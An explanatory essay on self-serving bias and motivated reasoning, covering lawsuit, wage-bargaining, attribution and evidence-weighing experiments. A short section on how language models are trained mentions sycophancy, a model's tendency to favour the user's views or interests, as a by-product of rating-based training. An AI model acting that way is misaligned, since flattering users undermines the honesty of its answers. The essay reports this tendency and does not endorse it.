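# Self-serving bias, and why knowing about it does not remove it

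## What self-serving bias is and how it is measured

People who stand to gain from one answer to a question tend to arrive at that answer and believe it. Psychologists and economists call this tendency self-serving bias. One of their standard cases is a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after the two collided. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave business students 27 pages of facts, testimony and witness reports from the case. Half played the motorcyclist and half the driver, and each guessed how much a judge had awarded based on the same pages. The students knew that the other side had the same file, and they could earn a reward for guessing close to the real figure. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who only read the file and guessed, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed $21,783 higher, on average,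 than those playing the driver.

Self-serving bias is a systematic shift of a sincere judgment towards the conclusion that benefits the person judging. "Systematic" means that most people in the same position shift in the same direction. "Sincere" means that the person believes the judgment and would give it even with nobody to impress and nothing to gain by saying it. The benefit may be money, as in a lawsuit, or it may be a grade, a reputation or a good opinion of oneself.

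### Three forms, and some things that resemble them

In social psychology, self-serving bias usually refers to the way people explain their own results. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) reviews decades of research in which people credited their good outcomes to ability or effort and blamed bad ones on luck, circumstances or other people. Drivers, for instance, tend to blame an accident on the weather or the other car, and to credit a near miss to their own alertness.

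Economists more often have judgments of fairness in mind. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, use the term for negotiators whose idea of a fair settlement leans their own way. An older example, which Babcock and colleagues recount, comes from Messick and Sentis (1979). They described a job on which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten, and asked what the ten-hour worker should get. Participants who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average; those who imagined the other person in that position said $30.29. (The hourly rate would give $35.71, so the first group came close to proportional pay, and the second landed about halfway between that and equal pay. Both rules have respectable defenders.)

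The bias can also affect how people interpret evidence. Hastorf and Cantril (1954) had Princeton and Dartmouth students watch a rough football game between their two universities and count the infractions. Students from each university counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

Lying and bargaining tactics can produce the same behaviour as self-serving bias. A plaintiff who expects $30,000 but tells the court she expects $50,000 is lying. If she names $50,000 in a negotiation to draw out a better offer, she is using a tactic, and the other side probably knows it. In both cases her private estimate may be accurate, and a penalty or a better bargaining procedure could get her to reveal it, whereas a plaintiff with a self-serving bias has no better estimate to reveal.

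Self-serving bias differs from prejudice against a group because it depends on what the person stands to gain or lose. Someone who thinks motorcyclists are reckless will favour a low award to a motorcyclist whichever side of the case he is on. If his bias is self-serving, his judgment should change when he switches sides.

Because of random error, two careful people who read the same 27 pages will usually name different figures, so disagreement alone does not show bias. Babcock and colleagues asked the members of a second group of 23 pairs to first write down the weaknesses in their own case. Those pairs still disagreed, but the defendant named the higher figure about as often as the plaintiff did. The average gap was $4,676, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in such an average) of $6,091, so chance could easily have produced it. In the pairs without this instruction,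 the gap was more than five times its standard error.

### The role effect

A single guess can't show whether a student plaintiff is biased. If she guesses $45,000, she may take the injuries more seriously than most readers do, in which case she would have named the same figure as a defendant. To find out, an experimenter would need her to judge the same file from the other side with no memory of her first judgment, which is impossible. Knowing that her guess is above the judge's award doesn't help much either, because many unbiased readers would also miss it, and most disputes in life have no sealed answer.

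A group of people makes the problem tractable, provided that chance decides who gets which role. The measure is the role effect:

**role effect = mean judgment in role A − mean judgment in role B, on the same facts**

Take six readers of the accident file. The three who draw the plaintiff's role guess $30,000, $45,000 and $60,000, a mean of $45,000. The three who draw the defendant's role guess $20,000, $25,000 and $45,000, a mean of $30,000. The role effect is $15,000. One of the defendants guessed as high as the average plaintiff, and one plaintiff guessed no higher than the average defendant, so nobody could pick out the biased individuals from this list. (With six people the difference could also be luck. Real experiments need many more.)

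The reason that this works takes a line of algebra. Let *n* be the figure a reader would have named with no stake at all. Suppose that role A pushes judgments up by an average amount *a*, and that role B pushes them down by an average amount *b*. Then

role effect = (mean *n* in group A − mean *n* in group B) + *a* + *b*.

Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of generous and stingy readers, and of motorcyclists and people who hate motorcycles, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The bracket therefore goes towards zero, leaving *a* + *b*. Without random assignment, the bracket can take any value. The football students had picked their universities long before the game, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their counts. This makes the gap between them weaker evidence than it looks.

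The formula works even if nobody knows the right answer. If two large groups drawn at random from the same population read the same pages and their guesses come out $20,000 apart, their roles moved at least one of the groups. But the role effect is only the sum of *a* and *b*, so we can't tell from it whether plaintiffs guessed higher because of their role, defendants guessed lower, or both. Finding out requires guesses from readers without a stake. In one version of the accident experiment, which the economist David Autor describes in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), some participants read the file and made their guesses before they learned which side they would be on.

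### Paying people to be accurate

A role effect alone does not show whether people sincerely believe their figures. The plaintiffs might have inflated theirs out of loyalty to the part, or to set up the negotiation that followed. This is a serious concern outside the laboratory. When Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) surveyed union and school-board negotiators about which other districts made a fair comparison, both sides had good reason to answer with the next contract in mind, and Autor lists "strategic statements" first among the study's limitations.

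Experimenters can discourage posturing by paying participants for accurate guesses. In the version of the accident experiment that Autor describes, each participant received an extra dollar if the guess fell within $5,000 of the judge's actual award. A plaintiff who believes that the judge gave $35,000 but writes down $60,000 gives up most of her chance of earning that dollar, and she gains nothing unless the inflated guess somehow improves her settlement. If plaintiffs still guess higher than defendants when both are paid for accuracy, they most likely believe their guesses.

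The strength of this evidence depends on the payment, and a dollar is not much. In the same experiment, every $10,000 of settlement was also worth a dollar, so a participant who thought her written guess would help her bargain had about as much reason to skew it in her own favor. Payment may also change guesses by making people think harder rather than by making them more honest. A gap that persists despite payment is therefore fairly good evidence of sincere bias, while a gap that disappears could have been posturing or carelessness.

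Both roles must also face the same conditions. In *Self‐serving biases*, a laboratory experiment on a simulated labour relationship, participants playing employers and employees had different views of fair performance. But employees bore a cost for the effort they chose, while employers answered hypothetically, so some of the difference may reflect that cost rather than bias.

Some judgments cannot be checked against a correct answer. The accident participants also said what they thought a neutral third party would call a fair settlement, and the experimenters had no ruling to compare this with. Paying participants for their guesses about the judge gives indirect support to their fairness judgments, since the same people made both in the same session, but it does not test the fairness judgments themselves.

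### Credit, blame and the question of motive

Explanations of success and failure are harder still to check, because no judge has ruled on why a particular student failed an exam. Studies of credit and blame also have a weaker design. The accident experiment holds the facts fixed and varies the participants' stake, but these studies compare explanations of a success with explanations of a failure, so the facts differ too. A student who has passed nine exams and fails the tenth has some reason to suspect that the exam was at fault. Shepperd and colleagues grant that part of the asymmetry is sensible, because people who could have foreseen or controlled a bad outcome would have acted to avoid it.

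Miller and Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, asked whether a motive was needed to explain the pattern. On their reading of the evidence, people did take extra credit for success, but there was very little sign that they deflected blame for failure. They also argued that even the credit-taking could come from ordinary inference. People mostly expect and try to succeed, so when they do, their own actions are the obvious cause. They see a connection between effort and results if their scores rise as they practise, but not if they keep failing however they practise. Shepperd and colleagues give the example of a boy who rehearses his lines, puts on his best shirt and asks a girl for a date. She refuses, and she refuses again after he gets a haircut and brings flowers. He may reasonably conclude that the cause is something other than his efforts, even if he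 has no need to protect his self-esteem.

Other psychologists reviewed the experiments and disagreed. They found the pattern for both success and failure in most experimental designs, and thought that motive explained it better. The most useful evidence comes from studies that vary how much the result matters. Miller (1976) told some participants that a test had well-established validity and others that it was new and unproven, and the first group was more self-serving. Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, pooled many experiments and also found that people showed more bias the more a situation threatened their view of themselves.

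Expectations also matter. Early studies seemed to show that men had more of the bias than women, until researchers noticed that men expected to do well at the tasks used, such as darts. Women showed more of the bias on tasks at which they expected to excel. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that we don't have to choose between motive and inference, because wanting to succeed can produce the expectation of success from which the inference starts. That seems right, and on either account people are usually sincere in the explanations they give.

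*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known source for the size of the effect. It combined 503 effect sizes from 266 studies to measure how far people gave more internal, lasting and general causes for good events than for bad ones. The average difference was *d* = 0.96, where *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.96 puts the average score for good events above roughly 83 percent of the scores for bad events. Psychologists commonly call a *d* above 0.8 large.

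The effect size varied considerably around the average. Mezulis and colleagues found 1.05 in samples from the United States, 0.70 in other Western samples and 0.30 in Asian ones. The bias also differed with age and was smaller in people with psychological disorders. Part of the cultural difference may come from what people are willing to say aloud. Shepperd and colleagues cite Japanese research in which participants were less self-serving when explaining their results in public than in private, because the pressure to make an impression hid some of the bias.

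### How a language model is made

Later sections discuss whether AI systems show a similar bias, and following them requires a rough idea of how a language model works. A language model is an AI system that predicts text. Its developers start with a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They run it over a huge amount of human writing, and at each point the function assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After enough of these adjustments, the function can continue a legal brief as a lawyer might, or a complaint as an aggrieved customer might. Much of the text was written by people with a stake in what they were describing, which is the main reason to suspect that a model could reproduce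 their slant.

At this point the model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions, so its makers train it further as an assistant. They give it examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own answers from people or other models, and adjust the numbers again to make highly rated answers more likely. Raters may also reward agreement, and one known by-product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour the views or interests of the user it is talking to.

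Finally, whoever deploys the model can use a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, to tell the model who it is and how to behave. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) note that the system prompt for OpenAI's ChatGPT is widely believed to begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT. Programmers using the same model through its programming interface can leave that line out, and some models then cannot reliably identify themselves. Lehr and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash questions such as which version of Claude, a rival model made by Anthropic, they were. Both answered this leading question with Claude 2.0.

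An experimenter can assign a model a role in one sentence, then change that sentence and nothing else. The same model can judge the accident file once as plaintiff and once as defendant, with no memory of the other occasion, which no human participant can do. Its answers still vary from run to run because the software usually picks each word partly by chance, so the role effect still has to be measured as a difference between averages. In their experiments through the programming interface, Lehr and colleagues queried the model 240 separate times in each condition.

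## Judging what is fair when one has a stake

Messick and Sentis's participants thought the ten-hour worker deserved more when they imagined being that worker, and they could appeal to either proportional pay or equal pay as a principle. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) argue that this kind of ambiguity makes the bias possible. People want a fair result, but when there is more than one standard of fairness, they tend to choose the one that pays them better.

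Roth and Murnighan (1982) ran a bargaining game with two standards of fairness. Two players had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each carrying a one percent chance of a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. They could split the tickets evenly, or they could give 20 to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player, so that each expected to win $4. The $20 player argued for the even split and the $5 player for equal expected winnings. Pairs failed to agree more often when the $5 player knew both prizes than when he didn't, so he seems to have held out for equal expected winnings when he knew enough to argue for them.

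In Van Avermaet (1974), participants filled in a questionnaire and heard that another person had done the same job but had spent more or less time on it or completed more or fewer sections. They then received $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, with instructions to take their share and send the rest. Participants who had worked longer and completed more sections than the other person kept $4.68, which is $1.18 above half, while those who had done less on both measures kept $3.33, only 17 cents below half. As Thompson and Loewenstein point out, nobody had told participants to be fair, so some of them may just have wanted the money. To show a bias in judgment, researchers need to ask people what they think is fair, separately from what they take.

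### Strikes over fifteen cents

Thompson and Loewenstein had 42 business students negotiate a wage at a small steel company in 21 pairs, with one student acting for the union and the other for management. Both read the same five-page description. Before negotiating, each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. They kept this answer from the other side and knew their grade depended on the deal they reached, not on the answer, so they had little to gain by skewing it. On average, the union side put the fair wage at $10.61 and the management side put it at $10.46.

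The pairs then exchanged written offers without speaking. Each exchange counted as a day. If a pair had not agreed after two days, a strike began, and its daily cost to both sides rose the longer it lasted. The average strike lasted 7.4 days. In the game, a seven-day strike cost management $1,435,000, while conceding the whole fifteen cents would have cost it $750,000.

Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes. The line that best fitted the data was

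**strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars)**

so an extra ten cents of disagreement went with about 1.4 more days. Disagreement about fairness accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length. At the average gap of fifteen cents, the equation puts about two of the 7.4 days down to the disagreement. It also predicts a strike of more than five days for a pair in complete agreement about the fair wage, so a good deal of the damage must have had other causes, such as each side hoping that the other would give in first.

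In a second experiment, 90 pairs bargained over teachers' salaries, and Thompson and Loewenstein gave some of them several extra paragraphs of background. These pairs read that the school board had provided full dental coverage and free day care, but that classes had grown and there was no longer money for teaching assistants. A separate group of 28 readers found this material balanced. Teachers who read it nevertheless thought a salary of $25,273 fair, compared with $25,122 among teachers who had not, while the board's idea of a fair salary did not reliably change. Pairs with the background also settled less often on the obvious compromise of exactly $25,000 (22 percent, compared with 43 percent of pairs without it).

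Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that more information can make a dispute worse, even when it is neutral and both sides have it. Their data support only part of this. The extra material raised the teachers' idea of a fair salary, and pairs who disagreed more about what was fair had longer strikes, but pairs who read the material did not have longer strikes than pairs who didn't.

Half of the pairs judged what was fair before bargaining and half afterwards. When negotiators judged beforehand, the correlation between their disagreement about fairness and the length of the strike was 0.50 (a perfect correlation would be 1). When they judged afterwards, the correlation was 0.07 and the disagreement was smaller, $170 instead of $355. People may have learned about the other side's case while bargaining, or they may have decided, after days of strike, that whatever they had got was fair.

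The correlation does not establish cause and effect. Stubbornness may lead a negotiator both to think a high wage fair and to hold out for it, in which case changing her mind about fairness would not shorten the strike.

### A lawsuit with a sealed answer

About 95 percent of civil disputes settle. The rest puzzle economists, because a trial leaves the two sides with less money between them than a settlement would. Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock studied this puzzle in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), using the file on the Texas motorcycle accident.

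After the participants had guessed the award and named a fair settlement, each pair had thirty minutes to settle. In the rules Babcock and colleagues describe, both sides submitted sealed bids every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If they didn't, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the bargaining continued. If a pair never settled, the judge's award applied and each side owed $25,000 in legal fees. In the version Autor describes, the defendant began with $10 in real money, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the case. If the pair failed to settle, the plaintiff finished with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44, and the other $5 went to legal fees.

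The 1993 experiment had 160 students. Plaintiffs guessed that the judge had awarded $38,953 on average, and defendants guessed $24,426, a role effect of $14,527. The role effect was larger, at $17,709, when students were asked what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. The judge awarded $30,560, which falls between the two average guesses, but another judge might have awarded $20,000 or $45,000, so the award cannot show how much each side contributed to the gap.

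Pairs with larger gaps between their guesses were less likely to settle. In the later experiment by Babcock and colleagues, the plaintiff's guess was on average $6,562 above the defendant's among the 39 pairs who settled, and $41,800 above among the ten who did not. The second average comes from only ten pairs, so its exact value deserves little weight, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

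Studies using other materials have found similar effects of role. Thompson and Loewenstein report that Raiffa (1982) asked people assigned to the two sides of a hypothetical lawsuit how likely the plaintiff was to win. The median answer was 75 percent among plaintiffs and 55 percent among defendants. More recently, Stark and Milyavsky found self-serving bias in students' predictions of a judge's decision and in their assessments of a fair value. The bias was greater in students with a strong need for definite answers.

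### Learning one's side before or after reading

The 1993 result has the same weakness as the strike experiments: combative people may both make one-sided guesses and refuse to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer addressed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by changing when people learned which side they were on. According to Autor, one group learned their roles first, then read the file, guessed the award, named a fair settlement and negotiated. The other group read the file and wrote down both figures before learning their roles, then negotiated immediately.

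According to Babcock and colleagues, participants who learned their roles late showed no self-serving bias and settled more effectively. The lack of bias was inevitable, because they made their guesses before they had a side, and any difference between future plaintiffs and future defendants could only be luck. The settlements are the real evidence, because those who learned their roles early and those who learned them late bargained with the same roles, money and fees, yet the people who had read the file without a stake reached agreement more easily.

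According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the design is that processing information in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate once one has made it. Suppose a plaintiff knows her role before she reads the file. She lingers over the motorcyclist's injuries and skims the evidence that he was careless, and by the last page $40,000 looks like the natural answer. A reader who doesn't yet have a role has no reason to skim either part, and when she later becomes the plaintiff she already has a figure, say $30,000, based on the whole file. If plaintiffs instead read the file evenly and only then let their wishes raise the figure, they could do this just as well when they learned their role after reading, and the two groups would have settled about equally often.

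The second group settled more often, which supports this account. This also counts against the suspicion that students in such experiments merely act the part of a greedy litigant, since both groups had the same part to act. Other effects may also have contributed. Writing a number down may commit people to it, whichever role they are later given, and those who learned their roles early had longer to grow attached to their side. Autor notes that once the analysis accounts for differences in the parties' perceptions, when they learned their roles no longer seems to affect settlement, as one would expect if the timing worked by changing those perceptions.

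It is less certain how the bias arises during reading. In the accident experiments, both sides also rated sixteen arguments, eight for the plaintiff and eight for the defendant, by how important they thought a judge would find them. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. But Thompson and Loewenstein had earlier found a bias in memory. Their negotiators recalled an average of 4.18 facts favouring their own side and 3.52 favouring the other, yet rated both kinds as equally important. These results may be compatible, because Thompson and Loewenstein asked only about facts that people had remembered, and a negotiator who dismisses an unfavourable fact while reading may not remember it an hour later.

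Outside the laboratory nobody gets to read the file first. A motorcyclist knows which side he is on from the moment of the collision.

### When a deal exists

A role effect shows that people disagree, but disagreement need not prevent a settlement. Suppose that the plaintiff expects the judge to award *p* and the defendant expects *d*. Going to court would cost them *c* and *k* in further fees. If both care only about money and are indifferent to risk, the plaintiff will accept any settlement above *p* − *c*, which is what she expects to take home from a trial. The defendant will pay anything up to *d* + *k*. Some settlement suits both of them as long as *p* − *c* is no greater than *d* + *k*, or

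**p − d ≤ c + k**

A plaintiff and a defendant can both gain from settling only if the gap between the awards they expect is no larger than the combined costs they would avoid. If the plaintiff expects $40,000 and the defendant $25,000, and a trial would cost each of them $25,000, the plaintiff will accept anything above $15,000 and the defendant will pay up to $50,000.

Two sides that both expect the judge to award $90,000 can still settle even if both are badly wrong, because only the gap between their predictions matters. A gap opens when each side is optimistic about its own chances. Neale and Bazerman (1983) studied a form of arbitration in which the arbitrator has to choose one of the two final offers, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100 percent. The negotiators' own estimates added up to 136 percent. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several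 later studies of lawsuits in which this mutual optimism often prevented a settlement.

Before the first bid in the accident case, the two sides can still avoid a combined $50,000 in costs by settling. Their predictions of the award differed by an average of $14,527 in 1993, so the average pair had ample room to settle. Even the ten pairs who never settled in the later experiment were $41,800 apart on average, which still left a deal that both sides should have preferred to a trial. Wrong predictions of the award therefore do not by themselves explain why such a pair would fail to settle at the outset.

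Differences between the two sides' predictions of the award explain more of the failure to settle as the half hour goes on. The parties can't recover fees they have already paid, so each failed round takes $10,000 off the costs they can still avoid by settling. By the fourth bid, only $20,000 is left. Pairs who had not listed the weaknesses in their own case were $21,783 apart on average. A pair with that gap could have found a deal in any of the first three rounds but not afterwards, so something other than the gap has to explain why they didn't settle earlier.

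### Refusing an unfair offer

The two sides may have been using ordinary bargaining tactics. If any figure between $15,000 and $50,000 would suit both, each has a reason to hold out for the end of the range that favors it. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) likewise assume that two sides may not want an agreement equally, even when a range of deals is possible.

The other candidate is fairness. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* reports Loewenstein's view that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff that seems unfair to them. An absolute refusal would be too strong for the accident data, since the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 apart on average and most pairs in these experiments settled anyway. A milder version fits better. Suppose that a settlement worse than one's own idea of fairness hurts by an extra α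 dollars for every dollar of the shortfall, and that a judge's ruling does not hurt in this way. If the plaintiff thinks *f* fair and the defendant thinks *g* fair, the condition for a deal becomes

**(p − d) + α(f − g) ≤ c + k**

When α is zero, the condition is the same as before, and a pair with the average gaps of 1993 could still settle at the fourth bid. When α is one, so that a dollar of unfairness hurts as much as losing a dollar, the left-hand side rises to $32,236 and the pair can settle no later than the second bid. A moderate dislike of unfair settlements can therefore cause an impasse where a disagreement about the judge alone would still have allowed a deal.

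The accident case can't show how large α is, because people who expected a generous award also tended to think a generous award was fair. The strike experiments had no judge whose award the negotiators could mispredict, yet strikes still lasted longer when negotiators disagreed more about what was fair. Gaechter and Riedl similarly argue that people's sense of entitlement influences negotiations independently of their legal rights. Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019) gave pairs a shared history that had left one partner richer, and found that this history could trigger self-serving beliefs about a fair settlement and lead to impasse in a later dispute.

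Wrong predictions may still be necessary for bargaining to fail, though about the other person rather than the judge. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, analyses a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, each gets a smaller fallback payment. The players have different ideas of a fair division, and each dislikes departures from their own. They can still make a deal if the proposer knows what the responder thinks is fair. She then offers just enough for him to accept, because she still prefers a deal to her fallback. Bargaining can break down if she believes that her own standard is impartial and assumes that he shares it, because she then underestimates the minimum he will accept and he refuses her offer.

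The evidence suggests that optimism about the judge narrows the range of possible deals, and that reluctance to accept an unfair one narrows it further. We cannot tell from the experiments how much each contributes.

### Teachers, school boards and lawyers

These findings all come from students playing for grades or a few dollars. *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, by Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, reports a survey about comparable districts that went to people who negotiate real contracts. According to Scientific American, Loewenstein and Babcock wrote to the presidents of Pennsylvania's school boards and the heads of its teachers' unions. Salaries in comparable districts help to set teachers' pay, so a union benefits if the districts chosen for comparison pay well, and a board benefits if they pay badly.

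The answers showed a self-serving bias, which Babcock and colleagues report was related to impasses in the negotiations. This is useful support from experienced people with real money at stake, but weaker evidence of cause than the accident experiment. Both sides may have answered tactically. Autor also asks whether the differences are really self-serving and whether some third factor causes them. Union leaders were not chosen at random, and a leader may know the districts where her colleagues have won good contracts better than she knows the rest. When a district's neighbours differ widely, both sides also have more towns to choose from, and agreement might be harder to reach for other reasons.

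Lawsuits offer another check on professionals. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser and colleagues, 2008) examined cases in which settlement talks had failed. Of the plaintiffs who turned down an offer and went to trial, 61 percent won less than the offer, and their average loss was $43,100. Optimism could explain this result, but some of it would appear even if plaintiffs had no bias. If their estimates were right on average, with random errors in both directions, those who guessed too high would be the most likely to refuse an offer, so the plaintiffs who reached trial would tend to be disappointed.

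Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience cures real litigants of the bias. A lawyer would have to lose many cases she expected to win before she suspected her own judgment, and she could blame the judge for each loss.

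## Judging evidence when one has a stake

A lawyer who blames the judge for every loss may be fooling herself without meaning to. She looks for an explanation, finds one that a fair-minded colleague might accept, and stops looking. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion to be true affects which evidence a person seeks, believes or remembers.

Kunda gives the best-known account of how this works in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argues that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They can deceive themselves without deciding to, because their wish affects the search for material, including which memories come to mind and which general rules seem relevant. They don't notice that the opposite wish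 would have brought up other memories, and perhaps an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

### Believing only what one can justify

People's beliefs seem to move only part of the way toward what would suit them best. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) got participants to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. The participants would presumably have liked to think that they meant it, since otherwise they had behaved badly or foolishly. They did rate the task more highly afterwards, but only at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a usual rating of about −0.45. In another experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but remained opposed. Kunda takes such results to mean that people consult their existing beliefs, which limit how far they can move.

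Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led some students to think that extraversion helps people succeed and others to think that introversion does. The second group recalled more times when they had been introverted, and in a separate study, students led to think the same recalled such times faster. But extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to think helps people succeed.

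Other results on memory are harder to interpret. People who had just been told that frequent toothbrushing was bad for them reported having brushed less often in recent weeks than people who had been told that it was good. The first group may have remembered selectively, or they may have remembered nothing in particular and reasoned that, since they disapproved of brushing, they probably hadn't done much of it.

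Wanting a particular conclusion can even lead people to use a better method. In one puzzle, participants estimate the probability that a certain car was green, and most wrongly ignore how common green cars are. When experimenters asked participants to answer as the green car company's lawyer, they took this into account and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Kunda notes that these participants may have searched for a rule that would help their client, or may just have thought harder and found the right rule.

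Thinking harder does not necessarily remove the bias, though. Sherman and Kunda (1989) gave people a detailed description of a study, with some reading that caffeine worsened a serious disease and others that it slowed the disease. Heavy coffee drinkers were harder to persuade of the first result, and people who consumed little caffeine were harder to persuade of the second. Readers who had a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's method and rated the method lower. They could still tell the method's stronger features from its weaker ones, so they had evidently read the description with some care.

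### What people notice and when they stop looking

Hastorf and Cantril's *They Saw a Game* examines how students saw a football game between Princeton and Dartmouth in November 1951. Princeton won, but its star player left with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player left with a broken leg. A week later, 86 percent of 161 Princeton students said Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36 percent of 163 Dartmouth students agreed, and most of the others thought both teams had started it.

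Hastorf and Cantril then showed the same film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who marked each infraction of the rules as they saw it. The averages were:

| | Infractions by Dartmouth | Infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Princeton and Dartmouth students saw about the same number of infractions by Princeton in the film, but Princeton students saw more than twice as many by Dartmouth as Dartmouth students did. Princeton students also judged Dartmouth's infractions more harshly, counting about two flagrant ones for every mild one, while Dartmouth students counted about equal numbers of each. A Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest who had heard about the infractions couldn't find them in his copy of the film, so he sent a telegram asking for the missing part.

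The experiment can't settle which group of students was biased. The Princeton students' count is the odd one out, which might suggest that they were. But the referees had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, so perhaps Princeton's students saw the infractions accurately and Dartmouth's missed half of them. Hastorf and Cantril concluded that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe. This seems too strong, since the two groups agreed so closely about Princeton's infractions.

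What people want to believe may also affect how long they look for evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992), participants judged a student's intelligence from cards they could turn over one at a time. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, in an account reprinted by Decision Science News, participants who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

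Ditto and Lopez's best-known experiment, also described in Decision Science News, used a fake medical test. They told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and had them put a drop of saliva on a strip and wait. They told some participants that a change of colour would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group got bad news and the second got good news. Participants with bad news waited longer before accepting that the test had finished, retested themselves more often, and thought the test less accurate.

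People treat political arguments in a similar way. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge let people choose whose arguments to read about gun control and affirmative action. Participants tended to choose sources on their own side. When they had to read both sides, they argued against the opposing points and uncritically accepted the ones they agreed with.

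### A stricter standard for unwelcome evidence

A little arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50 percent, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 percent. A piece of evidence favours a claim 3 to 1 if it is three times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when the claim is false. A reader who learns of it should multiply:

**new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence**

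Suppose a reader starts at even odds, then reads one item that favours the claim 3 to 1 and another that opposes it 3 to 1. Her odds become 1 × 3 ÷ 3 = 1, so she stays at 50 percent. Now suppose she wants the claim to be true, so she looks harder for flaws in the opposing item than in the supporting one, finds a few, and counts the opposing item as only 1.5 to 1. Her odds become 1 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, or 67 percent. She has moved towards the conclusion she wanted on balanced evidence, even though every flaw she found may have been real.

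The error also compounds. After five such pairs, her odds are 32 to 1, a probability of 97 percent, while a reader with the opposite wish is at 3 percent.

Selective search and selective memory can distort her conclusion just as much, even if she weighs everything fairly. For example, there might be four items of evidence, two on each side, all of strength 3. If she stops reading after two favourable items and one unfavourable one, or reads all four and forgets an unfavourable one, her odds are 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 3, a probability of 75 percent.

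Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested how people weigh mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. Students first saw a card with only the result, then read details of the method, with criticisms and replies.

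The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour over the whole session, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

When students read only a study's result, however, they reported moving towards it even if it was unwelcome. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty after reading that a study had found no deterrence, and opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards it after reading the opposite result. Students on both sides reported that the opposing study had made them more confident in their own view only after the experimenters had supplied details and criticisms. This fits Kunda's claim that people will accept unwelcome evidence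 if they cannot refute it. Because the experimenters supplied the objections, the experiment can't show how readily the students would have found them on their own.

The ratings have held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran the experiment again in 2014 with 118 people online, and supporters and opponents each rated the study on their own side about three points higher than the other. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial issues. *Seeing the same evidence differently*, a June 2026 article in the journal *Political Psychology*, treats such effects as well established, and asks whether they depend on people holding their view as a matter of moral conviction. (*Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) is about how the public rates experts, so the question has outgrown the death penalty.)

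The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up much less well. In the 1979 study, students reported how far their own opinions had moved. Later researchers measured the change by asking people for their opinions before and after reading the evidence. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found that people moved apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that real shifts from a moderate to a more extreme view do happen, but infrequently.

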